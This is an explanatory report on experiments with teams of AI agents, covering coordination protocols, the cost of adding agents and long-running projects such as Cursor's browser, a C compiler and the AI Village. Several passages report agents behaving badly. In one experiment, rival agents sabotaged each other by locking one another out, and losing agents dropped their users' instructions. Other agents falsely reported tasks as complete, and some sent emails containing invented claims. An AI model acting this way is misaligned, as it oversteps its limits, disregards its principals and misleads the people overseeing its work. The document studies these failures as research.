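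## Experiments on how to organise groups of agents

Anthropic gave its shop agent a chief executive, but it changed so much else at the same time that nobody can tell what difference the chief executive made. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by giving groups of agents the same tasks and changing only the coordination protocol, the rules that fix who acts when, who sees what and who assigns work. The central question is whether groups do better with assigned roles and a coordinator or with self-organisation, in which agents choose their own roles and divide the work themselves. Employers also need to know whether either kind of group does better than one agent working alone.

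### What extra agents add and what they cost

Suppose a company gives the Harlow renewal to three agents. One can count licences while another reads the contract and a third prepares the approval request, so the work may finish sooner. Each keeps only its own material in its context window, so the contract's small print doesn't crowd out the licence lists. They can also check each other's results.

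In return, they have to communicate. A group of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which makes 6 pairs among four agents and 120 among sixteen. Suppose one agent needs 60 minutes for a job, a group can share out 48 of those minutes, and every pair holds up the work for half a minute with messages. The job then takes

$$T(n) = 12 + \frac{48}{n} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

minutes. Four agents finish in 27 minutes and eight in 32, but sixteen need 75, longer than one agent alone. Sending all messages through a coordinator leaves only $n-1$ channels, but everything then has to fit into one agent's context.

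In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged the messages and file use in 1,902 runs in which up to sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small programs. The number of messages grew almost with the square of the team's size, mainly because the agents introduced themselves to one another at the start, but it levelled off in the largest teams. Unneeded agents also made work for the others. When only four of eight agents were given a part of the specification, the other four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask for everything.

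When agents divide up work, each knows things the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

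Agents built on the same model are also a weak check on each other, because they tend to miss the same problems, as the shop agent and its chief executive did. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their copies of the code the same name.

### Four protocols, from a coordinator to full autonomy

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Victoria Dochkina, March 2026) claims that agents that organise themselves outperform agents working in structures designed by people. The experiment compares four main protocols and covers more than 20,000 runs on invented business and technical tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system.

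Under Coordinator, one agent reads the task and gives every other agent a role and a phase of the work. The others then carry out their parts at the same time.

Under Sequential, agents act one after another in a fixed order. Each reads everything earlier agents have produced for the task, chooses its own role and adds its contribution. An agent can also drop out if it decides it has nothing useful to add.

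Under Broadcast, all the agents announce their intended roles at the same time. They then read the announcements and make their final choices, again at the same time.

Under Shared, agents can look up who did what on earlier tasks, but they all choose roles and act at the same time, without seeing what the others are doing on the current task.

An LLM judge gives each group's written answer 1 to 4 points on each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. Dochkina divides the total by 16, so final scores run from 0.25 to 1.

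| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Later test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | 0.503 | – |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the pilot included the hardest of four task levels and the later test did not. Sequential also outscored Coordinator with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 to 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 to 0.713).

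Dochkina describes Sequential's lead as 44% over Shared and 14% over Coordinator. These percentages depend on a scale that starts at 0.25. The judge gave Sequential 3.5 more points out of 16 than Shared and, in the later test, 1.7 more than Coordinator.

In a separate comparison, groups of eight agents either had fixed roles or chose their own. Choosing their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 (+3.5%) but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519 (−9.6%). Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from autonomy, though Claude's gain is about a third of a point out of 16.

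### Do self-organising agents win?

They do so only in a limited sense. The winning protocol, Sequential, imposes an order that the agents didn't choose, and the protocol with the most autonomy came last. Dochkina acknowledges this, calling Sequential a hybrid and arguing that neither maximum control nor maximum freedom works best.

Even the comparison with a coordinator is hard to interpret, because it changes two things at once. Agents in the Sequential groups choose their own roles and see their colleagues' finished work. GLM-5's results suggest that seeing the finished work matters more. GLM-5 did worse with free roles in the separate comparison, yet it gained 0.087 from Sequential, not much less than Claude's 0.108. A coordinator that assigned roles to agents working in order might do just as well, but none of the four protocols includes that arrangement.

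Dochkina also reports that quality held steady from 64 to 256 agents. These runs used the easiest tasks, which have three to five steps in a single field, and every group size scored about 0.96. At 256 agents, roughly 45% sat out the task. Quality also held steady between 8 and 64 agents with fixed roles, so self-organisation doesn't explain the result. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which tests whether groups can coordinate when the work is distributed among them, found that current models largely can't do so in teams of 50 and 100.

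The tasks most like the coordinator's job involve conflicting interests, incomplete information and no single correct answer. Groups running GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.614 on these, compared with 0.948 on tasks one level down. The judge gave the groups' work on these harder-to-settle tasks only 1.66 out of 4 for completeness.

The judge may also have influenced the ranking. Dochkina notes that LLM judges can prefer longer answers, which could favour a protocol in which each agent adds to what is already there. No people graded the work, and the protocol comparison has no single-agent baseline. The scores measure the quality of a written answer rather than sustained work, because no agent had to carry out its plan, chase a reply or deal with the consequences a week later.

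Other evidence gives little support to either side. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. It told some groups to form their own teams, gave others a list of teams to form, and gave a third set a "CEO" whose assignments everyone had to follow. The games were bad in every case, and the instructions made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. Eighty agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Groups running Opus 4.8 completed most of their changes, mainly because the agents kept out of each other's files. Only groups running Sonnet 5 completed most of their changes while sharing much code.

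Destefanis and Aste likewise found that naming one agent as coordinator brought no reliable improvement, and the agents didn't start routing their messages through it. Their coordinator had only a title, mentioned only in its own instructions, whereas Dochkina's controlled who did what.

Agents with complete freedom to organise themselves did badly on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identified 164 collaborations in about 60,000 technical discussions and counted only 11 of the collaborations (6.7%) as successes. The collaborations also produced worse results than a single agent did. However, these agents met by chance, and an employer would at least give its agents a common task.

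### When a group beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the comparison with a single agent that Dochkina left out. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of group. In some groups, agents worked separately and a program joined their results. Others had a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined a coordinator with direct messages. Success rates, averaged over the models, included these:

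| Kind of task | One agent | Group with a coordinator | Group debating as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis suits a group because one agent can study the regulatory news while others read company filings and assess the effect on operations. A single agent that worked through the same sources in turn produced a shallower analysis. By contrast, one agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. In the coordinated group, only the third agent did necessary work, while one researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

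The office result, which is close to zero, matters most here. It comes from WorkBench, a benchmark of short tasks with definite answers, so it can't show whether a group of agents would help with a week of loosely specified work.

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same total token budget. This isolates the effect of the structure, but it also gives each agent in a group fewer tokens for reasoning. A company that could afford to give every agent a full budget might see larger gains. These gains would be expensive, since groups with a coordinator achieved about a third as many successes per token as a single agent.

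The study also offers a rule of thumb that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues report that the rule was right in 94% of the cases used to validate it, but call it a practical guide and not a universal principle. On office tasks, debating groups did slightly better than a single agent, even though the single agent succeeded 63% of the time. Adding agents doesn't always help below the 45% threshold either. On command-line tasks, one agent succeeded 34% of the time and a coordinated group 28%.

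If the rule holds, better models will make groups unnecessary for many tasks that now benefit from them. Employers may also start delegating harder work, where a single agent again starts with a low success rate.

In the study, errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in groups whose agents worked separately, compared with 4.4 times in groups with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that fail rises far less, to about 1.1–1.3 times the single agent's rate.

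In programming, adding agents can sharply reduce success. *CooperBench* (2026) had either one agent or two add the same pair of features to a program, and success was up to 50% lower with two. In a further test, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent had only added one more feature that could fail independently, success would have fallen to 57% and then 47%. The rest of the drop would come from agents interfering with each other.

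### Where teams break down

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the results. Cemri and colleagues developed this taxonomy from 150 records of groups of agents at work, then applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven widely used frameworks.

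In a case from Destefanis and Aste, eight agents had to program an invoice calculation, with one step each. All ten runs failed over whether to round the figures after every step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding every time but never agreed, because the decision fell between two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. The notice deadline in the Harlow contract could likewise end up as no agent's responsibility if one agent handled the licences and another the approval.

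Failures of checking are a particular danger for protocols like Sequential. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated probabilities in stages. In one case, later agents passed on a confident estimate without noticing that earlier ones had found no real evidence for it. Letting agents criticise each other isn't a sure remedy, because in another case criticism led a group to abandon a correct minority view. Kozobarich saw agents in the AI Village treat agreement itself as evidence.

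*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported while building and maintaining such systems, and 63% matched none of the taxonomy's 14 kinds. A company that solved all its coordination problems would therefore still have many other faults to fix.

### Teams of up to twenty in a game world

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of agents longer tasks than most of these experiments did, set in an online role-playing game. In one task, ten agents have to forge swords and an axe. Miners dig ore and coal, a smelter makes iron bars, and smiths turn the bars into weapons. Each agent has its own skills and starting place, and the agents can coordinate only by chat.

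The 100 tasks involve 3 to 20 agents each, and 45 of them involve only three. Each agent takes one action per round. The round limits range from 25 to 55 and average 38, although the figure in the abstract is more than 50.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. All four are small or old models, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Gemini 3 Flash also played under other arrangements:

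| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Team without chat | 22.9% |
| Team without chat, following a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Team with chat | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent that sees all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

The plan may have failed to help because the agents couldn't revise it together when something went wrong if they couldn't talk. Chat made the biggest difference. The gain from the coordinator is less certain, because several of these percentages are consistent with a smaller set of 35 tasks, on which the ordinary team completed 54.3%. If the results do come from that smaller set, the coordinator accounts for only two more completed tasks.

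The single agent's poor result doesn't mean that office work needs a team. The researchers designed the tasks so that no agent had the skills to complete them alone, and an agent that plays every role with one action per round takes far fewer actions than a team.

Sending more messages didn't make agents more successful. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task, four times as many as Gemini. The most common communication error was asking about or repeating something already settled. The agents in AutoBuddy similarly reopened requests that someone had already answered.

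Shu and colleagues also report that less than a third of the best model's actions contributed to completing a task. But this average counts every action in a failed task as useless. In the tasks that Gemini completed, about 61% of its actions contributed.

### Local knowledge and central planning

A coordinator can divide work well only if it knows enough about the work. Rohit Krishnan argues in *Homo Agenticus*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, that replacing the workers with software doesn't make central planning work. The argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no planner could collect all the knowledge scattered through an economy. Copies of a model begin alike, but each then accumulates its own instructions, notes and history. An agent that has kept the licence register for a month will know which entries are unreliable, but its coordinator may not.

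For *Why Coase needs Hayek*, Krishnan tested three arrangements on 15 handwritten tasks. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, it acted as a hub that split each task among three workers, had the combined answer criticised, and then revised it. The third was a market in which three models bid for each task. A judge marked the winning model's answer, the result changed that model's reputation, and another model could try if the first one failed.

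The market and the single model both averaged 7.2 out of 10. The market cost $1.34 in total and the single model $1.69. The hub averaged 6.7 and cost $5.33. The single model did best on coding, where one agent has to keep the whole design consistent. The market did best on reasoning, scoring 7.1 against 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the hub. However, there was one probability problem that only the market ever solved. If the judge gave 10 points for the right answer and none for a wrong one, that problem alone explains the market's two-point lead over the single model.

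The experiment shows that a hub can raise costs and lower quality, but it hardly tests the argument about local knowledge. The tasks were new to every model, so the workers had no experience that the hub lacked. The market seems to have gained from letting a different model try again. Its bidding worked badly because the models' estimates of their own abilities were inaccurate, and 4 of 15 coding runs received no acceptable bid.

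Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could instead favour central control, because it can write down what only people on the spot used to know and can process far more information than a human planner. What an agent learns on the job is especially easy to centralise, because it is already text in the agent's notes or context.

Anthropic's test with the two options gives each side some support. Most groups failed to use facts that only one member knew, as Krishnan would expect. But one agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, so the knowledge was no obstacle once collected. Local knowledge limits a coordinating agent when there is too much of it for one context, when it changes too quickly or when confidentiality rules keep it apart, all of which happen in ordinary companies.

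Krishnan concludes in *Homo Agenticus* that a firm of agents still needs clear ownership, shared records and approvals, and that a coordinator is worth adding only if its benefits justify the overhead.

### Which work suits which structure

Groups have the clearest advantage when the work splits into independent pieces. Anthropic had 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview search 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents could choose where to look and coordinate on a forum, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws lay outside the assigned parts, and within those parts the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. A company checking thousands of supplier records could let some agents pursue whatever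 looks suspicious while others work through the list, so that the less interesting records are checked too.

When each step depends on the last, as in the Harlow renewal, one agent is usually the better choice if the material fits in its context. If a job is too large for one agent, Dochkina's results favour a fixed order in which each agent reads the finished work of those before it. The rounding failure shows why somebody must be responsible for each handover. Shared files can also replace many messages. In Destefanis and Aste's tests, shared files cut the text that eight agents produced by about 42% when the team had to piece together one specification from parts held by different agents, but added to the cost when the agents worked as a chain.

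Several separate attempts, preferably by different models, suit a hard question whose answer can be checked. When a judgment depends on scattered facts, letting one agent read everything is safer than having a group discuss it. If confidentiality rules this out, the group needs a procedure for bringing out what each member alone knows before it decides.

Somebody with authority has to resolve conflicting instructions, however the agents divide the rest of the work. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model it tested, the agents began sabotaging their rivals, for example by locking them out of the system. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. A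 company would probably want a person to decide which manager's request to drop.

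## Agent teams left running for days, weeks or months

Anthropic gave its groups of agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. That is long for an experiment on team structure, but an organisation has to keep its records and commitments in order for years. A group that works well for a day could lose track of its plans within a month, or drift into work that nobody needs. A simulation can cover a year of a company's business cheaply, and a few developers have left groups of agents running on real projects for a week or more.

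### A year of plans in a simulated IT company

Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated a year at a software company, with 15 agents acting as a boss, managers and workers in three departments. Their system, TaskWeave, breaks an annual goal into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans.

At each level, the agents follow the same four steps. They make a plan for that level based on the one above, then divide it into tasks for colleagues whose roles allow them to do the work. Afterwards, they use the results to identify delays and obstacles, and adjust the plan to account for them. If the annual goal were to cut software costs, the April plan might include the Harlow renewal, and the first week's tasks might include the licence count. If IT hadn't supplied its register by Friday, the agents would record the delay and change the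 plan.

TaskWeave also keeps a trace memory, which stores each result with the agent that produced it, the tools used and the earlier results it relied on. Before starting a task, an agent retrieves whatever that task depends on, so an agent writing the approval request would receive the licence count with its source. This might prevent the problem Kozobarich saw in the AI Village, where repeated summaries kept a conclusion but lost the doubts about it.

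Agents using GPT-4o-mini completed 71% of the items in their weekly plans on time and 95% eventually, compared with 77% and 91% for monthly plans. They eventually completed about 84% of the weekly items they had missed, but only 63% of the monthly ones. Finishing late is fine for a report, but notice to Harlow is useless if it arrives late.

The grading was fairly lenient. Another language model turned each plan into a checklist and judged completion from summaries of the agents' work, so the scores depend on what the agents reported, not on whether the company makes any money. An unambitious plan is also easier to complete.

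Zhu and colleagues argue that without such memory, agents gradually lose track of who does what, what each task depends on and what the plan was. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the memory or the planning cycle, because they consider the parts too closely connected to remove one at a time. Their results do show that the structure isn't enough by itself. With the same structure, GLM-4-Flash eventually completed only 68% of its weekly items, and Llama 3.1 70B couldn't produce plans clear enough to grade. Weaker models also gave too much work to a few roles.

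The simulated year cost $17.84 with GPT-4o-mini, or about ten cents per agent per month. All six models in the study are small or old, so current models would probably keep to their plans better but cost more.

### A simulated shop with a market

*MiniCorp* adds a market in which bad decisions lose money. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the staff of an online shop that sells products such as phone chargers. Every week the agents study the shop's sales and stock, write to each other and propose decisions, such as a new price or a purchase order. If the chief executive agent approves a proposal, it takes effect the following week. The designers fixed the roles but let the agents work out their own procedures.

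Of 30,248 items in the agents' work queues, 58% were left over from the week before, 31% came from a colleague's message or interruption, and 11% came from an agent's own plan for the week. The researchers regard this as realistic, since employees don't choose most of their work either. But the leftover work may also mean that agents weren't finishing things. If an item counts again each week that it stays open, the average item stayed open for about 2.4 weeks.

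The shop's profit depended on advice from people. New products rank low in search results because they have no sales history, so the shop has to advertise at a loss before it can sell much. The researchers told the chief executive and the advertising and finance leads to tolerate such losses in one 26-week run but not in the other.

| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $31,000 | under $200 |
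| Gross profit before advertising | $3,645 | $43 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | –$7 |

The agents sold almost nothing in half a year when left to themselves, but earned about $74 a week with guidance. These figures leave out refunds, written-off stock and overheads, so they don't show whether the company would have survived. There was also only one run of each kind, so luck could explain part of the difference.

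The guided company's listing agent showed some initiative. It identified which searches led to sales and rewrote a charger's title to match them, and weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 units at the same price of $24.95. The increase can't have lasted, because at about $4,700 a week this one product would have taken less than seven weeks to exceed the shop's entire 26-week revenue.

The researchers also put the company through ten difficult situations, running each one twice for eight weeks. It took the right action in 11 of the 20 runs. Two of these successes came in a seasonal dip, when the right action was to leave budgets and prices alone, and the agents did so because they were deadlocked. In both runs with a bad supplier, the agents inspected the goods and held back stock but never replaced the supplier. When they faced four urgent problems at once, they worked on the most noticeable one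 instead of the one that was getting worse.

Agents sometimes did better because they had colleagues. In one situation, the shop had switched off six listings as out of stock although the products were in the warehouse. The supply agent noticed but had no authority to switch the listings back on. The demand agent had the authority and the same data, but was working on something else until the supply agent wrote to it.

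In another case, the supply agent asked the demand agent to pause 19 listings that really were out of stock. The demand agent sent detailed replies full of data but never addressed the request, then marked the task as complete without pausing anything. A human coordinator spends much of the week chasing colleagues who do this, and a company staffed by agents evidently needs someone to do the same.

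### Fifty tasks are not a long run

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Skills to Talent*, present OneManCompany, a system that looks even more like a company. A human chief executive gives the orders. An HR agent proposes recruits from a marketplace of ready-made agents, an operations agent divides up the work, and no result reaches the next agent until a supervisor accepts it. The system scored 84.67% on PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, compared with 69.19% for the best earlier result. It cost $6.91 per project.

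This is evidence that the agents can develop software well, but not that they can keep an organisation running well over a long period. Each project starts with a full requirements document and ends when a program grades the result. An organisation could score well on 50 such projects and still forget a promise it made between the third and the fourth. The same recruits worked on the benchmark from the first project onward, so comparing early and late projects might have shown whether the team improved or deteriorated, which the single overall score can't show.

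The lead over earlier systems also mixes two changes. OneManCompany ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the best earlier result came from Claude 4.5 in a minimal scaffold, so the newer model may account for part of the 15 points. (The score probably includes partial credit, since 84.67% of 50 projects isn't a whole number.)

Yu and colleagues haven't measured the features of OneManCompany that would matter over months. The system reviews its agents every three projects, puts an agent on an improvement plan after three failed reviews in a row, and dismisses it if it fails the next one, so an agent can't be dismissed until it has worked on at least 12 projects. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether the reviews help would take long studies over many projects. Their other examples are short. One team wrote and emailed an article on popular software in under ten minutes, and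 another produced a research survey in under an hour.

### Three groups left to work

Real projects are harder to compare, because the people running them chose the task, changed the system as they went and wrote the account afterwards. Three of these accounts describe groups of agents that ran for a week or more. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had agents build a web browser. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The AI Digest, a research project, runs the AI Village, a group of agents that use models from several companies.

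| | Cursor's browser | C compiler | AI Village in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | Hundreds, with a peak of about 2,000 | 16 | 4 at first, later 11 |
| Duration | One week without a break | Two weeks | Nine months, for 2–5 hours each weekday |
| Cost of the models | Trillions of tokens | Just under $20,000 | – |
| Who set the goals | Cursor's engineers | Carlini | Staff, who set 16 goals |
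| Human help | New instructions and designs between runs | New tests and ways to divide the work | Technical help and new rules after incidents |
| Result | A browser that displays some real pages, with many bugs | A compiler that can build Linux | Small sums of money, events, websites and an audience |

### A browser in a week

The browser run attracted wide attention because, as Fortune (2026) explained, AI systems had until then worked without guidance for hours at most, and coordinating hundreds of agents on one large project had seemed futuristic. Lin, an engineer at Cursor, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the run produced over a million lines of code across 1,000 files. Even at ten cents per million tokens, each trillion tokens would cost $100,000.

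Cursor first let agents of equal rank organise themselves. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and updated the file. To prevent clashes, only the agent holding a "lock" was supposed to change the file, but agents kept the lock too long, forgot to release it or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

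Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. One had a single agent plan, assign, review and merge the work. It had so many duties that it randomly stopped delegating, did work itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't. The final design separates these duties. A planner writes tasks but no code, and can hand part of its area to a sub-planner. Each worker does one task without talking to other workers, then reports what it did and any concerns to the planner that requested the work.

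Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work, because hundreds of them had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also caused delays, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. Lin therefore accepted some errors, and reports that their rate stayed low and steady throughout the week because other agents soon fixed them. The work would still need a final clean-up before any release.

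Nobody intervened during the week, but people had made many of the important decisions beforehand. Early instructions to implement the web's standards led agents to pursue obscure features. An early version had a design that couldn't grow into a full browser, so the engineers started again. According to R&D World, the code uses Mozilla's Servo engine and other existing components, so the result wasn't entirely the agents' own work, and the browser shows black boxes in place of some images. Cursor's engineer told the programmer Willison that nobody had meant it for actual use.

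A less famous Cursor project is closer to ordinary work. Agents spent over three weeks moving the company's own product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed automated tests but still needed careful human review. Lin notes that the agents drift from the goal unless they are periodically given a fresh start.

### A compiler in two weeks

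The compiler project is the strongest example of agents working without a manager. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 with no coordinator and no messages between them. Each agent picked the next obvious problem and claimed it by creating a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same problem, the software that stores the shared code made the second choose another. After fixing a problem, an agent merged its changes with the other agents' work and deleted the file. Each new session started with an empty context, so the agent had to learn the state of the project from the code and the notes.

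A team of AI agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 per session. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

Carlini's agents succeeded with locks where Cursor's had failed, probably partly because Carlini's locked one problem at a time, while Cursor's all queued for the same file. The compiler also came with hundreds of failing tests, which divided the work before any agent had to. The models were different too, so the two cases can't show how much each difference mattered.

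The method stopped working when the tests ran out and the agents moved on to building Linux. Because that is one enormous task, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of Linux and the agents' compiler for a random selection of files. If the result failed, the bug involved those files, so each agent could work on a different bug.

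Carlini spent most of the effort on tests and feedback of this kind. Some agents also had assigned roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Toward the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini introduced stricter checks, but still couldn't get the agents past several limitations. Their compiler produces slower programs than GCC with all its optimisations switched off, and it relies on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, but concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates writing code (Willison, 2026).

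### A village with no test to pass

Agents in the AI Village have pursued much broader goals, such as raising money for charity or gaining readers, every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has a computer, internet access, a memory and a shared chat. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that they raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, recruited 39 people for an experiment with no control group and gained 98 newsletter subscribers. People in the chat helped them with the fundraising and the event.

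False beliefs spread easily between agents. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents agreed that the list existed, and each of them wasted over eight hours. Staff eventually removed o3 because it kept doing such things. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in its shop because it was clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the failures as system errors, which made it expect more of them, and its complaints led other agents to doubt their own computers.

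Office chores went wrong too. Gemini 3 Pro, whose goal was to empty an inbox, archived every message at once. In a contest to run the most profitable shop, the agents sold T-shirts in only one size each and, according to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), discovered this only after the contest ended. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects. Most of the emails contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities, and only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses.

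Newer models stayed on task longer and made fewer things up, but AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that a second charity campaign raised only $510, less than the first. The newer agents were at a disadvantage because people could no longer help them in the chat and the novelty had worn off. But they also directed most of their appeals at other AI agents, which had no money to give. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history instead of doing anything new. Someone reading an activity log from such a group would see agents hard at work, even when that work raised little money.

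One Gemini agent's notes changed meaning when it condensed its memory. It had sensibly listed some discussions to avoid because the agents in them were repeating themselves, but the list became a warning that the discussions could cause a "context collapse within the simulation". TaskWeave stores each result with its source, which is meant to prevent this kind of drift, but nobody has tried this method in the Village.

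Tekofsky adds that a single agent working on one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group. Tekofsky bases this on a few informed trials, and a weak agent in the group can hold back a strong one, but the finding gives employers little reason to pay for eleven agents on goals like these.

### What the software projects had in common

The browser and the compiler got further than anything in the Village, even though both are harder for most people than selling T-shirts. The essay *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I* attributes this to great effort and automatic checking. Both projects follow detailed published standards, so agents could make many attempts and keep the ones that passed. Four conditions seem to have mattered most, and each applies only partly to the coordinator's job.

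The agents had a target that a computer could check. A compiler either passes a test or fails it, usually within minutes. In an office, a program can compare the licence register with the purchasing system every night, but it can't determine which is right when they differ. A supplier's invoice or a bank statement is a better check, because it comes from outside and the agents can't edit it. Carlini used GCC as the same kind of check, but an invoice or statement arrives weeks later. No such check exists for whether a reminder was tactful, or for a deadline that nobody wrote down.

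The agents used shared files as their memory. A new agent could read the compiler's code and run it to see what worked, so it didn't need to remember earlier work. An organisation's files, however, can become outdated when the world changes. If the finance director leaves, the note naming them as approver stays in the folder, and no failing test reveals the error. Agents would need to check their notes against reality regularly, which is itself a dull recurring task.

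The work came in small, separate pieces, as much office work does. A company with 200 suppliers has 200 renewals, and a claim file for each could stop two agents from chasing the same person. But the renewals all draw on one budget and need approval from one finance director. If 40 agents each prepare an approval request on Monday morning, the director becomes a bottleneck, like the checking agent that Cursor removed, but is harder to remove.

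Finally, people designed the loop and kept improving it. They wrote the tests, noticed when all the agents were stuck on one bug and discarded designs that failed. Anyone doing this for an office would need to understand both the agents and the company's procedures.

Software also has an advantage that is easy to overlook, which is that developers can undo almost any change. Lin could tolerate a steady stream of errors because nobody was using the browser. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes to its records a day, 1% of them wrong, and an average error lasts half a day before another agent fixes it. The records then contain about

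$$1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 5$$

errors at any moment, which most companies could live with. But if one in ten of the wrong changes triggers a payment or an email to a customer, the company makes one mistake a day that it can't simply reverse. It could hold payments in a batch and check them before release, much as Lin proposes for code. That would suit a monthly payroll, but not a conversation with a supplier who expects an answer today.

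### What remains unshown about self-organisation

None of these agent teams both designed its own organisation and kept it going. People set the hierarchy in TaskWeave and the roles in *MiniCorp*. OneManCompany can recruit and rearrange its workers, but it starts with a fixed management team, and a person approves the recruits. Cursor abandoned self-organisation for a hierarchy. The AI Village gives agents the most freedom, but its staff set a new goal every few weeks, and no goal in 2025 took more than 80 hours of running time.

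Carlini's agents came closest, since they divided most of the work among themselves for two weeks. They didn't have to settle priorities between departments, decide who could overrule whom or replace an agent that did bad work. Carlini also didn't give the same budget to a single agent or to a group with a coordinator, so it isn't known whether letting the agents divide the work themselves helped. Dochkina's comparison of protocols has such controls, but it covers only single tasks.

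No published run meets the conditions an employer would need to see. A group of agents would have to run a real function, such as supplier administration, for several months, choosing their own division of labour and changing it when the work changed. For comparison, another group with assigned roles and a single agent would each have to do comparable work with the same tools and budget. The test would also need to count every hour that people spent rescuing the agents, because staff can keep almost any group going if they repair enough of the damage.

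### The case for optimism

The long runs do give good reason to expect more. Carlini's agents had no manager, no conversations and no memory of their own, yet they built a working program over nearly 2,000 separate sessions. In a later Cursor run, a major restructuring left the code badly broken, and the agents got it working again within days. Groups of agents can therefore make progress for weeks and recover from serious disorder if they get feedback from their surroundings about what is wrong.

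Models are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't produce a compiler that handled any large project, but its successor produced one that built Linux. The browser, the compiler and the Village's 2025 results all came from models that are now several releases old. The best current models can use notes in EBR-bench and get through most of ORGWorld's simulated days, and both abilities would help a team of agents that has to keep working for a long time.

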